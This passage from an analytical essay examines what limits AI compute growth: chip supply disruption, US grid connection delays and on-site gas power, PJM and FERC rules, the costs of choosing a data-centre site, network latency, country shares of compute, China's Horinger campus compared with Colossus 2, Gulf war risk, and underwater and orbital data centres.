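AI agents would keep working on chips already installed elsewhere, but the supply of new chips would run out within months. If only the logic factories stopped, processors already in production could keep deliveries going for up to about 16 weeks. If packaging stopped too, that would fall to about 8 weeks, and a blockade could hold up even finished chips. South Korean factories could still make HBM, but there would be few new processors to attach it to. Samsung and Intel together have only about a tenth of the world's advanced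 logic capacity, and moving a chip design to another manufacturer takes a long time. China would lose less because it makes some of its own AI chips.

The main damage would be lost growth. Computing power has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, so a one-year halt would leave the world with less than 40% of what it would otherwise have had, and a two-year halt with about 15%. Owners would probably keep old chips running longer and charge more for them. Rental prices for H100-generation chips were already rising in early 2026, even though the shortage then was much milder.

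The length of the halt would depend on what happened to the equipment. After a short blockade, the factories might restart within weeks or months. If the factories were destroyed, TSMC or its competitors would have to build new cleanrooms and buy new EUV machines from ASML, which makes only about 70 a year.

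## Where would the electricity come from?

Most US data centres run on the public grid, but the grid can't add capacity fast enough for the sites AI companies want to build next. Many of the largest will therefore run on their own gas plants at first. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that by 2028 on-site generation will power more than half of the data centres that open each year.

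### How a site connects to the grid

A developer first applies to the local utility, stating how much power the site needs and when. Engineers then simulate the grid with the new site connected, usually at peak demand and with a line or power plant out of service, to see which equipment would overload. From the results, they list the upgrades needed. Once the developer has signed a contract and paid a deposit, the utility builds a substation and any new lines, and often supplies the power in stages.

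Each step can take years. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, needs about two years for the connection studies alone, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) reports waits of about three years for US-made transformers and circuit breakers, and an average of more than ten years to complete a new transmission project. New power plants typically wait four to six years to connect to the grid. A site beside a strong substation may avoid most of these delays, but one that needs a long new line may not get full power for a decade.

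Speculative applications lengthen the wait for grid connections, because engineers have to study projects that nobody will build. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 GW in mid-2024, and that the applicants for 68% of that capacity didn't control the land. In Texas, developers were requesting tens of gigawatts every month in late 2025, but barely more than one gigawatt had won approval in the previous year. PJM, which has no queue for data centres, relies on utilities to forecast which sites will open, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). It has only recently tightened its checks on those forecasts.

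The United States has enough electricity for its data centres in most hours, but it may not at peak demand. Epoch AI calculates that 30 GW of AI data centres, the top of its range for late 2027, would use about 5% of average US generation. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the difficulty is getting electricity to the data centres, not generating enough of it. This is mostly right, but it leaves out peak demand. Utilities size a grid for a few very hot or cold days, so it has spare plants in most hours but may have none when demand peaks.

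### Why builders make their own power

On-site generation costs more than grid power, but waiting for a grid connection costs even more in lost earnings. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that a power plant for one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $5 billion. They think a model developer could earn $100 billion a year from that gigawatt, enough to recover the cost of the plant in 20 days.

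That is a best case, because it assumes customers buy everything the chips can produce. If only 20% of the compute served paying customers, the plant would take about 100 days to pay for itself. A company that rented out the compute, at the $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt that Pandey and colleagues assumed, would need five or six months to recover the plant's cost. All these periods are much shorter than the wait for a large grid connection.

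Elon Musk's company xAI showed that on-site generation could work. It started its first Colossus site in Memphis on rented turbines and truck-mounted gas engines, then connected to the grid and kept generators as backup. Other companies have since ordered far more equipment. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power at AI data centres, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 gas engines to power 1.4 GW of computing equipment, and Google is installing 930 MW of turbines in Armstrong County, Texas. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, found that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed leases involving more than 10 GW of on-site power.

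Very little of this on-site capacity is running yet. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power only about 3 GW of US computing equipment by the end of 2026. Many projects stall over financing before anyone orders a turbine. Lenders want a contract with a customer, the customer wants a credible opening date, and the developer can't offer one without paying deposits to equipment makers. Some projects have already failed, and their turbines are starting to appear on the second-hand market.

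Air permits are another common cause of delay. Regulators calculate how much a plant would emit if it ran at full power all year. If the total exceeds 250 tons of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, most gas plants need a full federal-style review, with air-quality modelling and public comment. Even in Texas, a permit can take a year or more. For Colossus 2, xAI put the data centre in Tennessee and the power plant just across the border in Mississippi, where the turbines could run without an air permit for up to 12 months as "temporary" units. In March 2026, Mississippi approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity. Opponents are challenging the earlier exemption in federal court. In New Mexico, a 1.3 GW Oracle site for OpenAI switched to fuel cells because of permit delays. Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it and cause less local air pollution. The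 site's gas pipeline was also late.

### Five ways to power one gigawatt

The table compares options for a site that draws one gigawatt all year, or 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours. Equipment prices and waiting times for gas are from Pandey and colleagues in December 2025, so buyers now probably pay more. The emissions figures are rough and assume that gas releases 0.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of heat, that small gas plants turn 40% to 45% of the heat into electricity, and that the US grid averages 0.37 kilograms per kilowatt-hour of electricity.

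| Option | Time to first power | Cost | Reliability | CO2 per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Often several years | About $530 million a year at 6 cents per kWh, plus upgrades | 99.93% on average | 3.2 million tonnes |
| Small gas turbines | 12 to 36 months | $1.5 to $2 billion per GW installed, plus fuel | Depends on spare units | About 4 million tonnes |
| Gas engines | 15 to 24 months | $1.7 to $2 billion per GW installed, plus fuel | Depends on spare units | About 4 million tonnes |
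| Solar with batteries | Perhaps two years | About $8 billion | Needs backup for long cloudy periods | Low, depending on the backup |
| Existing nuclear plants | Soon if running, 2027 or later for a restart | Set by private contracts | Steady, with stops for refuelling | Near zero at the plant |
| New reactors | 2030 or later | Perhaps $15 billion | Steady, with stops for refuelling | Near zero |

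The price of gas equipment in the table is well below the $5 billion that Holbrook and colleagues give for a whole plant. One reason is that an off-grid site needs spare machines. The engines at Shackelford County total at least 2.1 GW, about 1.5 times the power of the computing equipment, because they must also run the cooling and make up for engines under repair. At the 2025 prices, that many engines would cost $2.6 billion to $3 billion per gigawatt of computing. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from batteries, pipes, electrical equipment and price rises since then.

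The average US grid customer has power 99.93% of the time, which leaves about six hours a year without it. Off-grid projects plan for 99% to 99.9%, or between 9 and 88 hours a year without power, and connecting to the grid later would cut that about tenfold. Losing a few dozen hours a year would be a minor disruption to most AI agents' work, and a much smaller loss than opening the data centre a year late.

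Companies are choosing **gas** over other sources because it is available. The most efficient gas plants, combined-cycle plants, use the waste heat from a large turbine to drive a second one. They convert more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity and would emit about 2.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in the example above. But large turbines have waiting lists of several years, and a plant takes about two more years to build. Companies that need power sooner buy smaller, less efficient machines, which emit roughly 40% more carbon dioxide for the same electricity.

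**Solar with batteries** needs a lot of equipment to supply steady power. Panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their rated output on average, so a site would need about 4 GW of panels, covering roughly 100 square kilometres, and enough batteries to last about 16 hours. The panels and batteries would cost $8 billion, assuming $1.2 billion per gigawatt of panels and $200 million per gigawatt-hour of batteries. The site would save perhaps $300 million a year on gas, so it would take more than a decade to recover the extra cost of building it. It would still need gas or the grid during a cloudy week in winter. Batteries that last for days could reduce that need. Stonepeak's *The Grid Can’t Wait and Neither Can America* describes an attempt to do this at Pine Island, Minnesota, where Google, the utility Xcel and the battery maker Form Energy are combining renewable power with iron-air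 batteries.

**Existing nuclear plants** offer steady power with no direct emissions, but a data centre that buys a running plant's output leaves less for everyone else, and gas plants may fill the gap. A deal helps more if it adds supply, as Microsoft's restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania would, though OraCore says this will happen in 2027 at the earliest. *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, describes an October deal between Google and the power company Constellation for 890 MW of new nuclear supply.

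**New reactors** will matter later, if at all. Google's first reactor from the start-up Kairos is due in 2030. The two large reactors that opened at Vogtle, Georgia, in 2023 and 2024 cost more than $30 billion for about 2.2 GW, the basis for the table's $15 billion figure. Smaller designs may be cheaper, but nobody has built enough of them to know.

### Would flexible sites connect sooner?

A data centre could ask for power in all but the hours when the grid is most strained. Epoch AI describes arrangements in which a site makes substantial cuts to its power use about 1% to 5% of the time, or 90 to 440 hours a year, and in return gets power that the grid could not otherwise offer. Even a site that shut down completely for 440 hours a year would lose 5% of its annual computing, so it would take 20 years to lose as much as it would from a one-year delay in opening.

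The site could also keep its chips running by switching to backup power. Diesel generators are a poor choice for this, and gas engines or batteries would work better. Epoch AI calculates that a gigawatt-scale set of diesel generators might emit 100 tons of pollutants, the threshold for stricter federal permits, within a few hours.

Otherwise, the site has to pause work or move it. Training runs save their progress regularly, so they can stop and resume. More than half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to training and experiments, and a site with that mix could cut its load by about half without interrupting any agents. Some agents can also wait, such as one that checks a year of invoices and can finish later in the evening, but those answering customers can't.

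Moving an agent to another site is technically easy. Its history is mostly text, and 100,000 tokens are less than a megabyte. The other site can receive that almost instantly and rebuild the KV cache by processing the text again. The distance adds only milliseconds of delay. But the other site needs free chips, and a company short of compute won't leave many idle, so it would have to delay less urgent work there. The second site should also be far enough away to have different weather, since a heatwave can strain several neighbouring grids at once.

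Texas has begun to include such terms in its approvals. In May 2026 it approved an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data centre in Freestone County. Under the two arrangements of this type approved by then, the grid operator can order the data centres to cut their use or switch to backup power, and the plants to return their full output to the grid. They must comply within 30 minutes.

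A site can also combine a small grid connection with its own power plant. In an example from Holbrook and colleagues, a 1,000 MW data centre has 1,200 MW of generators and may draw up to 250 MW from the grid. The grid then needs far less new equipment, but if all the generators fail, the site has to cut its demand by at least 750 MW immediately.

The range of 1% to 5% is a rough guide that fits a shortage of power plants better than a shortage of power lines. A site behind an overloaded line might have to cut its use much more often. Sites would also have to cut their use for more hours as more flexible sites joined the same grid, because the added demand would create more peak hours.

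### What US rules require, and who pays

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states and wholesale power markets. States approve power plants and set the prices that utilities charge their customers. Most disputes over data centres involve both federal and state regulators, so they take longer to resolve.

In December 2025 FERC told the grid operator PJM to write rules for data centres beside power plants. Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers* explains that these include a "non-firm" service, which PJM can interrupt. In June 2026 FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their rules for large users within 60 days or propose better ones. It wanted faster studies, services for flexible sites and clearer information on costs. PJM replied in November with a plan to study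 new power plants and large users together, in one year instead of two, and to offer an interim service during upgrades. Developers can't use the new process unless FERC approves it, and PJM has asked for a decision within 120 days.

Faster studies won't help much if PJM has too few power plants. PJM holds auctions that pay plants to be available in a future year. Its auction for 2027/28 was the first to secure less capacity than it considers necessary for reliability. A June paper by PJM (2026) projects a possible gap of 50 to 60 GW within a decade. The July auction for 2028/29 secured 138,318 MW, which was 6,831 MW (about 5%) short.

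PJM now plans a one-time purchase to fill that gap, starting in March 2027. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) gives a maximum average price of $555 per megawatt per day, under contracts of up to 15 years. At that price, one gigawatt would cost about $200 million a year, or $3 billion over 15 years. PJM also wanted the power to cut off large users first if they had not brought new generation with them. FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

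The size of the shortfall depends heavily on forecasts. After utilities lowered their forecasts, analysts at the bank Jefferies calculated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW (*PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, Howland, 2026). Later in November, consumer advocates and PJM's market monitor asked it to postpone its next regular auction, saying the auction could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily (*PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, Howland, 2026).

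Energy-Storage.news reports that data centres accounted for $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of an earlier PJM auction, including $6.2 billion for data centres that did not exist yet. If some of these never open, other customers will have paid for power plants they didn't need. But if PJM leaves them out of its demand forecasts and they do open, it may have too few plants on the hottest days.

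PJM wants to divide the cost of its one-time purchase according to the growth of large users in each area. But it charges utilities and other suppliers, and FERC lets state regulators decide whether those companies pass the cost to the data centres or spread it across all their customers. The same problem applies to new lines. Consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's June order did not settle who pays for upgrades to the wider network (*FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, Howland, 2026). Higher household bills have made the division of these costs a political issue.

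On-site generation avoids part of the dispute, because the data centre pays for its own power plant. But if the data centre also relies on the grid for full backup, the grid operator has to keep lines and plants ready for it, even if it hardly ever uses them.

### China's advantage

China adds generating capacity much faster than the United States. According to Anthropic, China brought more than 400 GW onto its grid in 2024, compared with several dozen gigawatts in the United States, and typically issues construction permits in three to six months. The difference is real, though Anthropic had a reason to stress it because it was arguing for faster American permits.

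The 400 GW figure overstates the advantage because most of the new capacity was solar and wind. The new plants might produce about 100 GW on average, a quarter of their capacity, and much of that serves growing demand from factories and homes. Still, 100 GW would be twice the 50 GW that Anthropic expects the US AI industry to need in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that 30 GW of AI data centres would take only 2.5% of China's average supply, half the share they would take in the US.

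Despite its surplus of electricity, China does not have more AI computing capacity than the United States, because export controls restrict its access to the best chips and memory. A country can use extra electricity to run an AI workforce only to the extent that it has the chips.

### Is power or chips the tighter limit?

The waiting lists for grid connections are the best evidence that power is a tighter limit than chip supply. Companies would not pay $5 billion for a private plant, and accept worse reliability, if they could get a grid connection in time. Chipmakers may also produce more chips through 2027 than the data centres in Goldman Sachs' forecast could hold.

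Memory and advanced wafers remain scarce, which suggests that chips limit growth more than electricity does. AI companies have offered to pay for memory makers' new production lines, and they would have little reason to do so if they expected to leave many chips unplugged. If construction goes as fast as SemiAnalysis expects, there may be too few 3-nanometre wafers to fill the new sites in 2027. Power equipment is also a small part of a data centre's cost. The Stargate campus in Abilene should cost well over $40 billion, so even a $5 billion power plant would add only about an eighth.

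Supply can also respond to demand faster for power than for advanced chips. In December 2025 Pandey and colleagues counted 12 manufacturers with large orders for on-site generators. By September 2026 Holbrook and colleagues counted 22, including makers of ship engines and truck-sized generators. New suppliers of advanced chips cannot emerge this quickly. The 75 GW of on-site generators on order could power about 50 GW of computing equipment if they needed the same share of spare capacity as in Shackelford County. Even half of that by the end of 2028 would be a large addition to what the grid can supply.

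Power is therefore probably the tighter limit for many US sites through 2027, and chips are likely to become the tighter limit worldwide from about 2028. The second forecast is less certain because it depends on gas plants that mostly don't exist yet. If permits and pipelines delay most of them by two years, the power shortage could easily last until 2030.

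## What decides where data centres are built?

Developers mostly choose sites where they can get power soon. Electricity prices, taxes and climate matter less, because chips and servers make up most of a data centre's cost and sell for about the same price everywhere.

### What a year's delay costs

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a hypothetical 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries. In the United States, the data centre would be worth about $10 billion over its lifetime. The table shows how much each change would reduce that value.

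| Change to the US site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year later | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with 60% of it passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

Delay is expensive because a site of this size could earn nearly $200 million a month. In the model, the time from project approval to first operation is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Officials in the UAE can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, whereas an American project may have to satisfy several utilities, regulators, landowners and local governments.

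These times leave out early planning and assume a favourable region in each country, such as Texas in the US. The region can matter as much as the country. The average wait for a grid connection in the US is one to three years, but a new data centre in Northern Virginia may wait up to seven, the same as in Germany.

The conclusion that delay matters more than the cost of electricity depends on high prices for computing. The model assumes that each GB200 chip earns $10 an hour, or about $24 billion a year per gigawatt, roughly twice the rent that Pandey and colleagues assumed. In the model, 5% more revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5%. If the same ratio held for large falls, halving the rent would remove about 85% of the value. Waiting a year would then cost much less, and a country with cheap power could easily be a better place to build than one that builds quickly.

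Cheap power has not been enough to attract data centres so far. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, compared 85 countries and found that the cost of producing compute differs by only 12% to 20% between them. Small problems with regulation, finance or trust can cancel a country's cost advantage. Lokshin considers a country's credibility the main constraint, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues emphasise speed. These findings are compatible because Lokshin asks what holds back developing countries, while most of the ten countries in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model are rich ones that foreign customers already trust.

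Land and water rarely decide the choice, although the site has to be near a strong substation or a gas pipeline.

Fibre is even easier to provide. A one-gigawatt campus could run about a million frontier agents. If each wrote 45 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token, together they would produce only 1.4 gigabits per second. Even if every agent also received a one-megabyte screenshot every ten seconds, the total would be about 800 gigabits per second, and a modern pair of fibres can carry many times that. The campus mainly needs two separate fibre routes, so that one broken cable can't take it offline.

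### How far away can an agent be?

Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each 1,000 kilometres adds 10 milliseconds to a round trip. The distances below are approximate and assume a straight cable from New York. Real cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so actual times can be 50% longer or more.

| Data centre | Distance | Shortest round trip |
|---|---|---|
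| Texas | 2,500 km | 25 milliseconds |
| London | 5,600 km | 56 milliseconds |
| Abu Dhabi | 11,000 km | 110 milliseconds |
| Singapore | 15,300 km | 153 milliseconds |
| Opposite side of the Earth | 20,000 km | 200 milliseconds |

Suppose an agent in Abu Dhabi works on a customer database in New York, and each round trip takes 0.2 seconds. If it uses the database 38 times, the number of prompts in a typical coding session, distance adds 7.6 seconds. That is 0.3% of the 40 minutes that GPT-6 Astra spent on an average computer task. If each use triggered ten database queries, one after another, the delay would be 76 seconds, or about 3%. The operator could avoid most of this delay by running the agent's tools close to the database and sending back only the results.

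Coding, bookkeeping, translation and research can run almost anywhere. Phone calls need a fairly close data centre, because people begin to talk over each other when speech takes much more than 150 milliseconds to arrive, and the model needs some of that time to respond. Agents that steer machines or play live video games also need one nearby. Location also matters where laws require medical or government data to stay in one country. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a data centre's location really matters only for high-frequency trading. That claim is a good approximation for most office work, but it leaves out these cases.

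Distance matters more when fast agents have to work with one another. Economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an extreme case, an economy run by emulated human brains, or "ems", that typically run about 1,000 times as fast as people. A round trip of 0.2 seconds would feel to them like more than three minutes. Hanson expected most ems to crowd into a few very dense cities to avoid these delays, with much of the space used for cooling. Current agents write about two to seven times as fast as people think, so the same delay would feel like 1.4 seconds at most. At 100 times human speed, the top of Amodei's range, it would feel like 20 seconds, which would be a good reason to put agents that communicate constantly in the same building.

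### Why training sites are so large

During training, thousands of chips each process different text and then must combine their adjustments to the model before the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, they exchange about 2 terabytes, perhaps every few seconds. Thousands of short cables inside a campus can share this traffic. Each exchange would take 1.6 seconds over a link of 10 terabits per second between two campuses, so the chips would be idle much of the time unless they could calculate and communicate at the same time.

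A single campus is convenient for training but not strictly necessary. OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* describes the first Colossus site as the largest single cluster then operating, with roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 newer chips. It treats Google separately because Google is so good at training across several data centres.

An AI workforce needs much less communication between chips. Each agent's session runs on one rack or a small group of racks, and most sessions are independent of one another. A million frontier agents could run on a single 1 GW campus or at fifty 20 MW sites, some of which might be able to use existing grid connections.

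Companies still have reasons to concentrate their data centres at a few large sites. A large campus spreads the cost of its substation, power plant, permits and guards over more chips. If a company runs inference at its existing training campus, it can also switch chips between the two uses more easily. Each additional site that runs a model gives thieves another place to steal it, because every site needs a copy of the model's parameters. Even a trillion-parameter model can fit on a single storage drive.

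### Which countries have the chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The figures below for Europe and for 2031 come from the *Compute Forecast* for the Europe 2031 scenario, which builds on Dean's work.

| Region | Share now | Forecast for 2031 |
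|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | just under 70% |
| China | about 10% | about 15%, measured by power |
| Europe | about 5% | slightly above 5% |
| Everyone else, including the Gulf | the remainder, perhaps 13% | about 11% |

The United States leads largely because American companies buy most of the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own about 71% of the world's AI compute, and they have mostly built at home. Epoch AI gives the same reason for the decline of Germany, Japan and France, which once led in supercomputing. The five largest campuses that Epoch AI tracks, ranked by planned power, are all in the United States, including a 1,750 MW Stargate site in New Mexico and Meta's 1,632 MW Hyperion.

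**China's** share is hard to measure. The Europe 2031 forecast puts it at about 11% by power but only 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same computing. The 5% looks too low. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled. The median implies that China has about 2 million in all, or 12% of the world total of 17.1 million given in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) also treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds.

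Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) reports an estimate that foreign clouds will give them the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The location of chips is therefore only a partial guide to who uses them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) equated the American lead in compute with ten times as many AI workers. The customs shares suggest about seven times as many, and including rented chips would further lower the ratio between American and Chinese companies.

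**Europe** is slow to connect data centres to the grid and has few companies that buy chips on this scale. In June 2025, when OpenAI's Abilene campus received its first Nvidia chips, the European Commission was collecting 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its planned "AI gigafactories". A year later, construction had not begun on any gigafactory. The Europe 2031 forecast nonetheless expects European capacity to grow from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW in 2031, with 37% of it in France. Most of Europe's current capacity is in the Nordic countries, which have hydropower and a cool climate. The forecast assumes that companies complete most of their announced projects, which seems optimistic, and even then Europe would barely keep its share.

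Elsewhere, companies have announced nearly 24 GW of gigawatt-scale projects. The UAE and India account for about 5 GW each, South Korea for 4 GW, Canada for 3.6 GW, Saudi Arabia for 3.5 GW and Brazil for 2.5 GW.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

In 2000, China generated a third as much electricity as the United States. By 2024, it generated nearly two and a half times as much. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, suggest that this could help China narrow the gap in AI.

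Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye left one zone out of their estimate because it has so few cooling towers that it probably holds no powerful AI chips. They estimated that the four finished buildings in the other two zones could support 286 MW of computing equipment, based on the size and number of the buildings' cooling units.

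Three of the four seem to be running. Some images show coloured "ghosts" on the cooling towers, which means the fans were turning, and vapour was rising from at least one tower. The fourth should open in December 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, which lowers its estimate of the power now in use to 170 MW.

To estimate the number of chips, Cottier and Bye matched the buildings' opening dates with Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and use. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older 910Bs. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

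Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. The figures for it come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| IT power per H100-equivalent | 2.1 kW | 0.85 kW |
| Land clearing began | October 2023 | February 2025 |
| First AI chips running | June 2025 | October 2025 |
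| Projected computing power | 141,000 in early 2028 | 1,824,000 in early 2027 |
| Projected IT power | 351 MW | 1,531 MW |

Horinger therefore has 18% of the IT power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing power, or 13% at the top of the interval for Horinger. Epoch AI puts the cost of Horinger at $6.4 billion and that of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion. Both work out to about $38 million per megawatt, so Epoch AI probably derived them from power, which would make them weak evidence of what Huawei paid.

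Colossus 2, in the United States, reached 946 MW less than 16 months after land clearing began, while Horinger, in China, took 34 months to reach 170 MW. The main reason is probably a shortage of chips, rather than slow permits or a lack of electricity. A copy of Colossus 2 would need nearly 1.5 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and Huawei had sold only about 907,000 by the end of March 2026. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

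The gap may be somewhat smaller for running agents, because that depends heavily on memory. A 910C has 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, a lot for its speed. Colossus 2 has only about eight times as much total memory as Horinger.

China has a larger site than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a campus with 123,000 H100-equivalents, possibly used by ByteDance. It could reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027, about a fifth of what Colossus 2 should have by then. The AI company DeepSeek is reportedly planning a site of roughly one gigawatt in the same region, and part of it could open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

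China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) seems to contradict all this. It reports that the company Envision has finished a site designed for up to a million AI chips and a million petaflops, or 10^21 operations per second. That speed would equal about 1 million H100-equivalents if it is for 16-bit numbers, or half as many if it is for 8-bit numbers. But these are design figures for the building, and filling it would take more chips than all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March.

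### Should companies build in the Gulf?

The Gulf states have energy, money and governments that can approve a project quickly. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a data centre in the UAE is worth about 3.5% more than the same one in the United States. The Gulf is also closer to customers in India and East Africa, and a company that builds there doesn't have to wait for an American grid connection.

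That calculation leaves out the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, which disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah and made it harder to attract skilled workers. Iran's military publicly threatened Stargate UAE, the site planned for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. Many ordinary insurance policies don't cover acts of war, such as an Iranian drone hitting an Amazon data centre.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also modelled two war scenarios. In a short war, construction takes six months longer, costs other than computing equipment rise by 10%, and war insurance costs 0.5% of the investment each year. The UAE site is then worth 1.7% less than the American one. In a long war, with a one-year delay, a 20% cost increase and insurance at 1%, it is worth 7.8% less.

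Insurance could cost far more than this. One estimate put the price after the fighting began at $5 million for $100 million of cover, or 5%. A 100 MW site costs about $3.8 billion at $38 million per megawatt, so full cover would cost $190 million a year if the 5% rate was annual. Two years of such premiums would exceed the UAE's whole advantage over the United States, which is worth about $350 million. Prices may fall again, and owners might insure only part of a site, but the risk of war matters more than cheap electricity.

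Building data centres abroad also carries the risk of foreign control. A host government can tax a site, inspect it, demand local partners or threaten to shut it down. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this power to that of oil exporters, and think that hosting even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute might let a government do real damage. But the host also depends on foreign companies for chips and new models. Liu and Turobov (2026) argue more generally in *AI supply chain country report* that neither hosting an activity nor being home to the company behind it is enough to give a government control.

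The danger that an attack poses to an AI workforce depends on how much spare capacity the company has elsewhere. At about a kilowatt per frontier agent, the UAE's planned 5 GW could run roughly 5 million agents. If an attack cut the power, most of them would have no chips to run on elsewhere, even if the company kept copies of their histories in other countries. The Gulf therefore makes more sense as one of several locations for work that can wait than as the only site for urgent work. Spreading work across sites protects less against theft of the model, because even a modest Gulf site would need a full copy.

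Epoch AI expects that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the global construction of compute, but could slow it and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

### Data centres at sea and in orbit

Seawater cools servers well. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed capsule with more than 850 servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left it there for two years. The capsule used about 240 kilowatts, roughly as much as two current AI racks. The servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of a similar group on land, probably because the capsule contained dry nitrogen and there were no people inside to jostle the equipment. Microsoft later ended the project.

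In October 2025, a Chinese company finished building an underwater data centre off Shanghai. It is powered mainly by offshore wind and designed for 24 MW, about a fortieth of the IT power of Colossus 2.

Putting a data centre underwater mainly saves on cooling, and the saving is small. In the Carnegie model, a hot climate accounts for only $60 million of the $10 billion cost of a 100 MW site, so avoiding that cost would leave little to pay for pressure-proof capsules, undersea cables and a ship to lift the servers for repair. An underwater site also still needs power from a wind farm or the grid. It might make sense for a coastal city with no land to spare.

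Putting data centres in orbit deals with the more expensive problem of getting power quickly. In the right orbit, solar panels are in sunlight almost all the time and need hardly any batteries. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so panels that convert 25% of it to electricity would need to cover about 3 square kilometres to supply one gigawatt. A solar site on the ground would need roughly 100 square kilometres for the same steady power.

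Cooling is harder, although space is cold. There is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of temperature:

heat radiated per square metre = emissivity × 5.67 × 10^-8 × temperature^4

At 60°C, a radiator with an emissivity of 0.9 gives off about 630 watts per square metre from each side. Getting rid of a gigawatt of heat would take about 0.8 square kilometres of two-sided panels, or more if sunlight or heat from the Earth also warmed them. That is a large area, but smaller than the solar panels needed to generate that much power, so cooling doesn't rule out data centres in orbit.

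Launch costs might decide whether data centres are built in orbit. If the satellites weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which would be light by present standards, one gigawatt would weigh 10,000 tonnes. Launching it would cost $15 billion at $1,500 per kilogram, three times the price of a private gas plant for a gigawatt of computing, or $2 billion at $200 per kilogram. Neither figure includes the satellites themselves. Google's researchers think launch prices could fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, and that orbital power could then compete with the energy costs of a data centre on the ground.

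Repair is probably the most serious remaining problem for data centres in orbit. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about half of them because of faults in the GPUs or their memory. If every such fault meant a dead chip, about 9% of the chips would fail each year. Technicians on the ground can replace failed chips, but a satellite operator would have to launch more or accept the loss. Radiation would cause additional errors. Failures would be less disruptive when running agents than when training models, because a failed chip would interrupt only the sessions on it, and those could restart on another satellite.

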